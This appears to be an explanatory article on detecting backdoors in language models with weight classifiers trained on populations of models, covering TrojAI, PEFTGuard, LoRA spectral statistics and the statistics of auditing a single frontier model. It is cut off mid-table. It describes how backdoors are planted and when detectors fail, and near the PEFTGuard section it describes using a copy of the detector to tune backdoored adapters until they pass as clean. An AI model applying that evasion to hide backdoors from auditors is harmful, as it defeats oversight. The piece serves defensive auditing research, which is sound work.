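# Auditing a single frontier language model with weight classifiers trained on many models

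## How a population of models trains a weight classifier

A weight classifier is a machine-learning model that takes another neural network's parameters as input and outputs a label or score for that network. The label usually indicates whether the network hides a malicious behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. Each training example is an entire trained network with a label, so researchers train a population of hundreds or thousands of networks, some clean and some deliberately sabotaged, and fit the classifier to them. The approach was developed on small image and text classifiers, which a laboratory can produce by the hundred. No such population exists for a frontier language model, one of the largest and most capable general-purpose systems of its day. The reliability of a weight classifier's output for such a model depends on what the classifier learned from its training population.

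### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) defines a network's weights as "the numbers that set the strength of each connection". The weights and a smaller set of constants that the network adds along the way make up its parameters. The smallest networks in that study had 433 parameters; large language models have billions, most of them arranged in matrices. A layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by such a matrix and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit the training data.

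Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an already trained network, the base model, instead of from random weights. A developer might fine-tune a general language model on medical questions or on examples of polite refusals. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights gives the delta, written ΔW, which is the change that fine-tuning made to each weight.

Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, so each new version takes as much storage as the base. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which takes less storage because it freezes the base matrix W₀ and learns only a change of restricted form, ΔW = BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. Together, B and A form a LoRA adapter. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like its base when training begins.

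Adapters save space because an adapter of rank r stores only r times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) states. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, or 128 times fewer. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and shrank the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer can also add BA into W₀ before release, so that the recipient gets full-size matrices and no separate adapter.

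### Backdoors and model organisms

A backdoor, or Trojan, is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the standard example, a traffic-sign classifier labels every sign correctly, except that it labels a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a certain sticker on it. The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data by adding the trigger to some examples and giving them the wrong label, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with that label.

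Ordinary accuracy tests are nearly useless for detecting a Trojan. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers of handwritten digits. The clean classifiers reached 98.47% accuracy, and those with a small patch as a trigger reached 98.35%. When shown the trigger, the Trojaned classifiers gave the attacker's chosen answer 99.76% of the time.

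To test a detector, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know. Alignment researchers deliberately train such models and call them model organisms, a term borrowed from biology. The post *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued for building "in vitro demonstrations" of dangerous failures, and the practice has since spread well beyond backdoors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that the model does not admit to when asked directly. Researchers can train a classifier on some labelled model organisms and test it on others kept out of training.

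### The 2019 recipe

Xu and colleagues designed their system, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, for a buyer who receives a finished network from a stranger, has a little clean data for the same task, and wants to know whether the network contains a Trojan.

The buyer begins by training shadow models, stand-ins that perform the same task as the suspect network. In the main experiments there were 2,048 clean ones, which differed only in their random starting weights, and 2,048 Trojaned ones. Since the buyer cannot know the attacker's trigger, each Trojaned shadow model gets a random one. A mask m fixes where the trigger goes, t is its pattern, α its transparency, and a clean input x becomes

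x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x),

with the attacker's chosen label in place of the true one. Outside the mask the input stays as it was; inside it, the pattern covers the input more or less completely. The shadow models need not be good. Trained on 2% of the available data, those for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 39% accuracy against 61% for the networks under test.

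The next step represents each shadow model as a feature vector, a list of numbers that has the same length for every model. Xu and colleagues fed each model ten inputs, called queries, and joined the outputs into one list. With ten classes, that makes 100 numbers per model. They then trained a small two-layer network, the meta-classifier, on the labelled vectors. The queries started as random noise, and the same training adjusted them toward inputs on which clean and Trojaned models give different outputs.

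Finally, the buyer sends the tuned queries to the suspect network and passes its answers to the meta-classifier, which returns a score. For handwritten digits, the preparation took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and scoring a network took less than three milliseconds. This was practical because the digit network is small. It has roughly 281,000 parameters, based on the layer sizes the paper lists, and training a copy took 12 seconds.

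Meta Neural Trojan Detection classifies a network from its answers, so it is not a weight classifier. It needs no access to the network's parameters, apart from the word-embedding layer in the text task. A weight classifier is otherwise built the same way, but its features are the parameters themselves or numbers computed from them. This removes the need to find an input that makes a Trojaned network behave oddly, but it produces an enormous number of features.

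### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector gives a score between 0 and 1 to ten networks, five with a backdoor and five clean.

| Networks | Scores |
|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.35 |
| Clean | 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

An auditor who flags every network scoring above 0.5 catches four of the five backdoored networks, a true positive rate of 80%, and wrongly flags one of the five clean ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 avoids flagging any clean networks but catches only three backdoored ones. Lowering it to 0.33 catches all five backdoored networks but wrongly flags two clean ones.

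AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one. The ten networks form 25 such pairs, and the backdoored network scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC can only be computed for a group of networks, and it doesn't determine the threshold needed to judge a single network.

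Meta Neural Trojan Detection averaged an AUROC of 0.97 across nine combinations of task and attack, with a low of 0.89 on film reviews. Much of its performance depended on having labelled examples of trojaned models. A variant trained only on clean shadow models was erratic, near perfect on electricity-meter records but no better than chance on two other tests.

### Linear classification of raw weights

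Weight classifiers were a natural fit for TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final account of the programme. In each round, the organisers released labelled clean and Trojaned networks for some task, and contestants submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on networks they had withheld.

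Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, used a very simple detector. They joined all of a network's parameters into one vector and tested whether a flat boundary could separate the vectors of clean networks from those of poisoned ones. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability.

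A classifier trained on a hundred or so examples, often with tens or hundreds of millions of features, fails unless most of the features are removed first. Huster and colleagues tested each parameter tensor (one layer's matrix, say) separately and kept the 25 that best separated held-out clean networks from poisoned ones. Within those tensors, they scored each weight by how far its AUROC was from 0.5, in either direction, and kept the top 1,000. They rescaled each tensor by its standard deviation and, where the networks shared a pre-trained ancestor, subtracted the ancestor's weights so that the classifier's input was the delta. For networks trained from random starting weights, they also sorted the values in each tensor, because such networks can hold the same units in a different order. They had to train a separate classifier for each architecture.

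The same base configuration ran in every round, while rival entries were in general tailored to the round.

| TrojAI round | Task | Labelled training networks | AUROC, linear classifier | AUROC, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | image recognition | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
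| 15 | question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Five of the six results are strong for such a simple method, but it is less clear why the method works. When Huster and colleagues plotted average weight size for one round, the clean and poisoned networks overlapped almost entirely, even though poisoned networks might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given the size of each tensor separately still reached 64% accuracy. So the weights carried information about the poisoning, but nobody could say in advance what form it would take, and the classifier had to learn it from the population of models.

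The size of the population therefore matters. The method generally needed about 50 networks per architecture. Round 9 split 210 language networks among nine combinations of task and architecture, so each classifier had only about 23, and many did poorly. With extra networks from the test set added to training, the average AUROC was 0.77. On the hardest task, detection was worse for RoBERTa than for two simpler language models, which fits the conjecture that a network with spare capacity can absorb a backdoor and show fewer signs of it.

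Round 13 failed for another reason. The hidden test networks had different triggers from the training networks, and their distribution also differed more generally. The linear classifier's ranking fell to chance. TrojAI also graded detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes. Lower is better, and answering "50%" for every network would score 0.69. The linear classifier scored 1.14 because it was often confident and wrong, so an auditor could not have told from its scores that the networks had changed.

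### The shared assumption

Both works assume that the target comes from the same distribution as the training models. Huster and colleagues build this assumption into their set-up, where the labelled networks are samples from a "model generation process" that consists of a choice of architecture, starting weights, data, training settings and attack. An error rate measured on fresh samples from that process estimates the error rate on further samples from it. The measurement doesn't support an estimate for a network made in some other way, even if the AUROC is high.

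These classifiers can work even when the assumption does not fully hold. Xu and colleagues chose random triggers to make their distribution wide, and their detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.89 on trigger shapes, attack goals and attack methods that the shadow models had never included. Architectures absent from training reduced AUROC more, to between 0.81 and 0.90 on a task of telling cats from dogs. Huster and colleagues trained on small clothing-image networks with one trigger and tested on another, and the sorted version of their classifier scored between 0.83 and 1.0. But in all of these tests, the shadow models and the targets performed the same task, and the networks were small enough to train in large numbers.

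Later results from TrojAI suggest that even ordinary differences between models can matter. Reese and colleagues report that many detectors still worked when the architecture or source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. They also found that weight analysis became less effective as models got larger and as reference data became scarcer, and they list models above seven billion parameters among the areas the programme covered only partly or not at all.

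## What goes wrong when there is only one model to audit

Suppose an auditor trains a weight classifier on a thousand small models, runs it on one frontier model and gets a score of 0.8. A short argument suggests that the auditor has learned almost nothing:

1. A weight classifier learns whatever separates the clean models from the bad ones in its own population.
2. Its measured error rates hold only for further models from that population.
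3. A frontier model differs from the population in size, architecture, training data and post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a usable assistant), and few or no comparable models exist.
4. Therefore nobody knows how often such a score is wrong.

Every step is open to a serious objection, and some of the objections partly succeed.

### What the classifier learns

A classifier can learn to use any difference between the clean and bad models it is trained on, whether or not the backdoor caused it. If the bad models in a population had all trained for longer, a classifier could do well by detecting long training. TrojAI's organisers looked for this kind of specialisation by running detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. Reese and colleagues report that one team's entries for round 3 did well on that round but poorly on rounds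 2 and 4.

The natural response is to train the classifier on a wider population of models. Xu and colleagues, whose shadow models already had random triggers, add that a defender can include a new kind of Trojan and retrain, though the defender has to know about that kind first. Results from TrojAI partly support retraining on a wider population, since another team's detectors handled a wider range of models from round to round.

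A better approach is to look for a trace that a backdoor almost always leaves. In an image classifier, a trigger that works on every input must make the network assign all kinds of images to the attacker's chosen class. The final layer has one row of weights per class, and the row for that class tends to accumulate large positive weights, so its sum stands out. A TrojAI team from the University of California San Diego checked for this with Dixon's Q-test, a statistical test for a single outlier in a small sample. The test compares the rows of one network with each other, so an auditor can compute it without any other networks. But the natural variation between rows depends on the architecture and the dataset, and Reese and colleagues suggest using a large collection of clean and Trojaned networks to set the threshold. A language model's backdoor also may not favour any one row, because the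 hidden behaviour may be a long answer made of ordinary words.

### Where the error rates hold

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) gives the general result behind the second step. Nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy on new cases without some assumption about how those cases differ from the old ones, even if they know the old distribution completely and know what the new inputs look like.

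A detector can fail on models that differ only slightly from those it was tested on. In one TrojAI round on large language models, the official test set included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers later took the best detectors from four teams, all with an AUROC of 1.0, and ran them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. In the worst case, the AUROC fell to roughly chance. A similar change in a question-answering round lowered the median detector's AUROC by less than 0.05. These detectors used various methods, not only weight analysis, but whatever the method, an auditor could not have predicted the loss from the size of the change.

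A network's weights determine whether it has a backdoor, so the rule linking weights to labels must be the same for small models and frontier models, and only the mix of models changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Under it, an auditor can estimate a classifier's accuracy on a frontier model by giving more weight to the labelled models that resemble it. This requires some labelled models that do, and a small model does not even have the same number of weights. A classifier can reduce every network to the same short list of statistics, but then the rule itself can change, because the same statistics may accompany a backdoor in one kind of model and innocent training in another. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this, in which a detector's AUROC was 0.26 on a type of adapter absent from training, meaning that clean adapters usually scored higher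 than backdoored ones.

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes an upper limit, from learning theory, on how far a classifier falls short of the best possible one in a new domain. The limit depends on the classifier's complexity, the number of training examples, how much the two domains differ, and the error of the best single classifier for both domains together. So an error rate can carry over, approximately, to models that are similar enough. But estimating how much the domains differ takes a sample of models from the new domain, and estimating the best single classifier's error takes labels for those models. An auditor with one unlabelled model has to assume both values.

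### How isolated a frontier model is

Experiments in this field have used models much smaller than frontier models. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested networks with about 2,000 parameters. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) used adapters for models of two to three billion parameters, and Pitzalis and colleagues went up to 13 billion. The linear classifier of Huster and colleagues is tied to one architecture, so it could not score a frontier model.

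Size itself also makes the auditor's task harder. Because spare capacity can hide a backdoor, Reese and colleagues expect a detector for large models to need finer features, and perhaps more training models to learn them from. But large models are the scarcest. Quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) adds another difficulty because it can produce patterns that resemble a backdoor or hide one.

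Still, a frontier language model resembles a small one in that both consist of repeated layers. A TrojAI team at the research institute SRI exploited this by treating a network's layers as an unordered collection, so that the detector could in principle work on architectures absent from its training data. The team reasoned that a Trojan in part of a network often affects the whole. Its detector used histograms of the weights and reached AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.98 in five rounds, though the team conceded that the assumption about layers was strong and might not hold.

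A frontier model has a base model, a series of checkpoints from its own training, and often earlier releases. Anyone who has the base model can fine-tune it again to create as many sibling models as the budget allows. The shortage of comparable models is therefore partly due to limited access and money. This is the most promising objection to the whole argument, although models fine-tuned in an afternoon may not resemble one that went through months of post-training.

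### Using a score without an error rate

A score with an unknown error rate might still help an auditor decide where to look. Reese and colleagues propose using weight analysis as a fast first screen, followed by trigger inversion, a search for the input that sets off the backdoor. If the search succeeds, the auditor can demonstrate the backdoor directly, without relying on the score.

Ranking models by score works best for someone who has thousands of adapters to screen and time to examine only a few. With a single important model there is nothing to rank, and a low score of unknown reliability is a poor reason to skip the search for a trigger. The search may also fail. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context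 of a conversation. If the search fails after a high score, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

### Three different shortages

The complaint that there are no other models like the target conflates three separate shortages, and fixing one may not help with the others.

| What is missing | Consequence | What would help | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings to train on | No classifier fitted to this architecture | Clean and sabotaged fine-tunes of the target's base, or an encoder that accepts other transformers | Whether the learned signs also appear in the target |
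| Clean siblings to set a threshold by | No known false alarm rate | Clean models held out of training and comparable to the target | How many bad models the threshold misses |
| A confirmed bad frontier model | No measured detection rate at this scale | Model organisms built from a frontier model | Whether a real attacker's backdoor looks like the planted ones |

An auditor who can train a detector without backdoored models may still need them to test it. Kabra and colleagues trained their detector using harmless defects, such as dead neurons and amplified weights, instead of backdoors, and it needs no base model for comparison. But to measure how well it worked, they still needed 50 clean and 50 backdoored models of the same tiny architecture.

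An encoder that accepts any transformer also supplies a score without a threshold for flagging a model. A set of clean sibling models can supply that threshold, but it can't show that the detector would catch a bad model, since even a detector that output random numbers would have a well-controlled false alarm rate. Testing that requires bad models, and there is no known public collection of frontier models with confirmed, maliciously planted backdoors. Developers can plant backdoors in copies of their own models, but they then measure only how well the detector finds backdoors they planted themselves.

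### How many clean models a threshold needs

For clean siblings, the size of the shortage follows from a short calculation. Suppose an auditor has m reference models known to be clean, and a detector that gives higher scores to more suspicious models. The auditor compares the target's score with theirs and computes

p = (1 + number of references scoring at least as high as the target) / (m + 1).

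Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. Suppose the target is clean and exchangeable with the references, meaning that every ordering of the m + 1 models was equally likely before anyone looked at the scores. Ignoring ties, the target is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks, so an auditor who flags it only when it ranks first has a false alarm rate of exactly 1/(m + 1).

The numerator is at least 1, so p cannot be less than 1/(m + 1), as *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) also points out. A false alarm rate of 1% requires 1/(m + 1) ≤ 0.01, which means at least 99 references.

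| Clean references | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

With no references, the p-value is always 1, whatever the target's score. A better detector doesn't help, because the smallest possible p-value depends only on the number of references. Ninety-nine references are enough for one test at the 1% level, but not always for several. An auditor who tests for 20 hidden behaviours and wants at most a 1% chance of any false alarm can divide the 1% equally among the tests. Each test then needs a p-value of 0.05% or less to count as a detection, which takes at least 1,999 references.

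The guarantee is also an average over all the reference sets the auditor might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates how a set with unusually low scores makes p-values too small. With 99 independent references, the real false alarm rate exceeds 2% whenever none of them is in the top 2% of clean scores. This happens with probability 0.98⁹⁹, about 13.5%.

Contaminated references cause the opposite problem. If one of the 99 has an unnoticed backdoor and outscores the target, the target's p-value is at least 2/100 and misses the 1% threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses why standard conformal p-values become conservative in such cases, so that the auditor raises fewer false alarms but misses more bad models. Siblings are especially prone to this problem because a backdoor in their common base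 may survive in all of them, which makes the target look normal.

Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet. A frontier model might outscore 99 quick fine-tunes of its base simply because its post-training was longer and more varied. The p-value would be 0.01, but it would be evidence only that the developer trained the target differently from the references, which the auditor already knew.

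### Thresholds and averages that belong to a group

Published detectors often use methods of setting a threshold that make sense only for a group of models. Pitzalis and colleagues placed theirs just after the n-th highest score, where n was the known number of backdoored adapters in the test set. They did this to measure how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from clean ones, and they say that practical use would need a threshold set without knowing how common attacks are. For a single model, n is either 0 or 1, and the auditor is trying to find out which. The rule would flag the model if the auditor assumed n = 1 and clear it if the auditor assumed n = 0, whatever its score.

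Normalised features raise a similar problem. A detector may subtract a feature's average over a bank of reference adapters and divide by its standard deviation, so that the classifier receives the number of standard deviations from the bank's average. Suppose a feature averages 2.0 in the bank, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A target with a value of 3.0 is two standard deviations above average, which looks suspicious. But if clean models of the target's kind average 3.0, the target is ordinary and looks anomalous only because of the choice of bank. The auditor cannot compute the right average from the target alone, because the average of one value is that value and the difference between them is always zero.

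Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that each new model family needs its own labelled set of adapters to set the normalisation and the threshold. Their set for each family had 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters.

### What a positive result would be worth

Even an auditor who knew the error rate could not work out how likely the target is to be bad without also knowing how common bad models are. Kabra and colleagues report a true positive rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 20% on their toy networks. Suppose, generously, that both rates held for frontier models, and that 5% of such models had backdoors. The 5% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure.

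Out of 1,000 models, 50 would have a backdoor, and the detector would flag 47 of them. It would also flag 190 of the 950 clean ones. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a flagged model is bad:

P(bad | flagged) = (0.94 × 0.05) / (0.94 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.047 / 0.237 ≈ 20%.

Four out of five alarms would be false. A flag would still be informative, since it quadruples the probability that the model is bad, and a pass would be more reassuring, since only 3 of the 763 unflagged models would be bad. But few developers would withdraw a flagship product over a 20% chance that it is bad. For a flagged model to be as likely bad as clean, at the same true positive rate, the detector would need a false positive rate just under 5%. With the ranking method above, that requires at least 20 exchangeable clean references.

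This assumes that the two rates carry over to frontier models. If the detector flagged clean and backdoored frontier models equally often, perhaps because all large models differ so much from the tiny ones it was trained on, a flag would leave the probability at 5%. If it flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones, as happened for one adapter type in the tests by Pitzalis and colleagues, a flag would be mild evidence that the model is clean. An auditor with one model and no reference models cannot tell which case applies.

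### Who holds the base and the checkpoints

The developer of a frontier model is far better placed to audit it than anyone else. The developer has the base model, the intermediate checkpoints, and records of what went into each training stage. It can compute the delta, fine-tune clean siblings with something close to its real post-training recipe, and plant backdoors in copies to test whether a detector finds them.

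Outsiders usually have much less to work with. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data and process. The programme's own access was also limited. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, but TrojAI could begin work on large language models only after Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023.

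Developers who publish a model's weights do not always publish the base model. DeepSeek released the base checkpoint from which it trained R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, so an auditor could subtract the base weights from R1's and fine-tune new sibling models from the same base. OpenAI released only the post-trained versions of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, so an auditor had no official base checkpoint for either step.

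| Position | What it has | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Base, intermediate checkpoints, final weights, training records | Compute the delta; make clean and sabotaged siblings with a realistic recipe |
| Auditor of an open model with a published base | Base and final weights | Compute the delta; make siblings, but guess at the developer's recipe |
| Auditor with final weights only | Final weights | Score the raw weights; fine-tune descendants, which may inherit any backdoor |
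| Customer using the model over the internet | No weights | Test behaviour only |

A customer who reaches the model only over the internet cannot run a weight classifier and must rely on the developer or on an auditor the developer admits. But Reese and colleagues warn that insiders with legitimate access can insert triggers or poison datasets more easily than outsiders. The organisation with the best reference models may therefore also employ the saboteur, and an outside auditor who borrows those models must trust its assurance that they have not been tampered with.

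## Classifying the change from a shared base

An auditor who has the target's base model can examine the delta instead of the full weights. For each weight matrix in the network, it is

ΔW = W_target − W_base,

taken entry by entry, so the two matrices must have the same shape. A LoRA adapter needs no subtraction because its product BA already is the delta. A weight classifier trained on deltas predicts whether the later training was malicious, and its output does not cover the base.

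### What subtraction removes

Two siblings with the base W₀ have weights W₀ + ΔW₁ and W₀ + ΔW₂. They differ by ΔW₁ − ΔW₂, so everything they took over from pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) cancels. If the second model came from another base, V₀, the difference would be

(W₀ − V₀) + (ΔW₁ − ΔW₂).

The term W₀ − V₀ depends on the data, settings and random starting weights of two pretraining runs. It is usually much larger than the fine-tuning term and is unrelated to whether someone planted a backdoor during fine-tuning. A classifier trained on only a few hundred examples can easily overfit to variation in this term.

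Common ancestry also makes individual weights comparable across models. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Such a change is called a weight-space symmetry. Because of this symmetry, two networks trained from separate random starts can have similar units in different positions, so the weight in row 7, column 12 of one may not correspond to the weight at that position in the other. Siblings inherit the order of their units from the base, and fine-tuning rarely changes the weights enough to disturb it. A coefficient that a classifier has learned for one weight therefore applies to the same weight in other siblings.

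A LoRA adapter's delta is also compact because its rank is limited. Full fine-tuning does not limit the rank, so a frontier model's post-training may change the weights in many more directions.

If a linear classifier trains on siblings of a single base, the subtraction itself makes no difference. Such a classifier multiplies the weights W by coefficients c and adds a constant b, and

c·(W − W₀) + b = c·W + (b − c·W₀).

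Since c·W₀ is the same for every sibling, it only shifts the constant. The benefit comes entirely from the siblings sharing a base. Subtracting the base is necessary when a detector measures the size or shape of the change, because the base's weights are much larger than the change and would obscure it.

### Learning within one model tree

*Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) measured how much common ancestry helps. In the paper, a model tree is an ancestor and all the models fine-tuned from it, directly or through other models. Two models with the same architecture belong to different trees if their ancestors were pretrained separately.

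They trained two populations of 500 small image classifiers. Each network learned to recognise 25 kinds of object, drawn at random from a pool of 50, and a linear weight classifier had to predict which 25. In one population, every network started from its own random weights. In the other, all 500 started from a common ancestor, a network trained for a single pass over pictures of 25 other kinds of object. The weight classifier's accuracy was 0.844 with the common ancestor and 0.502 without it, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its inputs were the networks' weights without the ancestor's subtracted, which fits the algebra above.

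Adding models from the same tree to the training set raised accuracy, while adding models from other trees lowered it. A classifier trained on 350 models from one tree scored 0.844 on that tree, but its accuracy fell to 0.752 when the training set also included 350 models from a second tree, and was 0.724 with four trees. The networks were tiny and the task had nothing to do with backdoors, but the result suggests that an auditor with too few sibling models could make the classifier worse by adding unrelated ones.

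Many public models have plenty of relatives. Horwitz and colleagues examined about 250,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for model weights, and found that half of them belonged to 20 family trees.

A linear classifier for a large network needs a separate coefficient for each weight and label, and the total can exceed a billion. Horwitz and colleagues therefore designed ProbeX, which multiplies one weight matrix by a set of learned input vectors, compresses the results and uses them to make its prediction. They tested it on three trees of vision transformers. Each model had learned 50 of 100 kinds of object, and ProbeX predicted which ones with an accuracy between 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.61 to 0.67 for a linear classifier with 25 times as many parameters. Simple summaries of each layer, such as the mean and variance of its weights, did little better than guessing.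 ProbeX has to be trained again for each new tree.

### PEFTGuard and the raw update

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) applied a weight classifier to adapters for language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Each attention layer of a transformer has four weight matrices (query, key, value and output) that control how the model combines information from different words. In most of the experiments, the adapters changed only the query and value matrices.

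Sun and colleagues built a population of adapters by drawing random subsets of a dataset, poisoning 5% of the examples in some of them, and training one adapter on each subset. They then multiplied B by A, so that adapters of any rank produced updates of the same shape, and stacked the query and value updates from all layers. Meta's Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so each adapter became a stack of 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or about 1.07 billion numbers, eight times as many as the rank-256 adapter itself stores.

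An ordinary neural network with an input of that size would be impractically large. PEFTGuard begins with a convolutional layer, which slides small learned filters across the matrices and produces a much smaller output. A few fully connected layers then turn this output into a label, clean or backdoored. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolution with simple averaging over blocks of the matrices, accuracy fell from 98% to 50%, although the AUROC of 0.74 indicates that some information survived.

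The accompanying collection, PADBench, holds 13,300 adapters, of which 9,300 are for Llama-2-7B. The triggers include a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence, an unusual grammatical structure and a biblical writing style. Each classifier used only part of the collection, typically 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters, with 400 for training and validation and 100 for testing. The closed-world results were almost perfect.

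| What varied | Settings | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset and attack, on Llama-2-7B | 11 | 98.3–100% | 0.984–1.000 |
| Base model | 7 | 98.3–100% | 1.000 |
| Adapter method | 5 | 98–100% | 1.000 |
| Which attention matrices the adapter changed | 6 | 100% | 1.000 |

Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier for each setting, so the results for the seven base models in the table come from seven separate closed-world tests. A base with matrices of a different size always requires a new classifier. However, the training population can be fairly small. On one dataset, a classifier trained on 100 adapters reached 97% accuracy, and one trained on 200 reached 100%.

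Sun and colleagues also ran Meta Neural Trojan Detection, a 2019 system that classifies a network from its responses to tuned queries. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on RoBERTa models that judged film reviews, but only 0.51 on Llama-2-7B models that followed open-ended instructions. PEFTGuard scored 1.0 on both. Reading the update can evidently detect hidden behaviour that a few queries miss when that behaviour is a free-form answer.

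It is less clear what the classifier detects. With one adapter method, AdaLoRA, the planted backdoors worked on average only 11% of the time, yet PEFTGuard classified every adapter correctly. The adapters were labeled by whether their training data was poisoned, not whether the backdoor worked. Detecting failed attacks is useful, but the classifier may be relying on some other trace of the poisoned data, such as the toxic answers in it, and a different attack might not leave that trace.

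An attacker can also use the classifier itself to evade detection. Sun and colleagues trained a copy of PEFTGuard on the same data and used it to adjust backdoored adapters until they looked clean. In one configuration, every adjusted adapter passed, accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 97%, and the trigger still worked 46% of the time. They emphasise that evasion weakens the backdoor, but an attacker might well accept a weaker backdoor.

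### Five statistics of an update

A much smaller set of features may be enough. In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a backdoor should concentrate the update in a few directions because it is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response.

Singular value decomposition makes this idea precise. It writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

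ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each piece takes the part of the input that lies along the direction v and produces output along the direction u. The singular value σ is the strength of that piece, and the list runs from strongest to weakest. An update of rank r has at most r singular values above zero. The whole list is called the spectrum.

The table compares two invented rank-4 updates. The singular values of each add up to 10, but a single direction dominates one of them.

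| Statistic | Definition | Spread: 3, 3, 2, 2 | Concentrated: 7, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading singular value | σ₁ | 3 | 7 |
| Frobenius norm | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | 5.10 | 7.21 |
| Energy concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Spectral entropy | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is σₖ's share of the total | 1.37 | 0.94 |

The entropy of four singular values is highest, at ln 4 ≈ 1.39, when they are all equal. A backdoor that concentrates the update should therefore lower the entropy and raise the other three measures.

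The fifth statistic, kurtosis, cannot be calculated from the spectrum. It measures how far a few extreme entries stand out from the rest, and equals the average fourth power of the entries' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A 4 by 4 matrix with a single entry of 4 and zeros elsewhere has one non-zero singular value, equal to 4. So does the matrix formed by multiplying each number in (1, 1, −1, −1) by each number in (1, −1, 1, −1). The two matrices therefore agree on all four spectral statistics, but the first has a kurtosis of about 14 and the second has a kurtosis of 1.

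Training settings also affect the statistics differently. If a higher learning rate doubled every entry of the update, the leading singular value and the Frobenius norm would double too, while energy concentration, entropy and kurtosis would stay the same. A detector that relies on the first two could wrongly flag a clean model as backdoored because it was trained with a higher learning rate. This may be one reason training settings disrupt so many TrojAI detectors.

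### From 97% to 100%

The first version of the detector used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. All had rank 16 and targeted layer 21, the most informative layer in preliminary tests. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues summed the updates to the four attention matrices, computed the five statistics of the sum, and expressed each as a number of standard deviations from the clean adapters' average. They mapped these values to the range from 0 to 1 and combined them using weights learned by logistic regression. Kurtosis and energy concentration together received about 80% of the total weight. The detector classified adapters that scored above 0.718 as poisoned.

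The later version changed the features and widened the test.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
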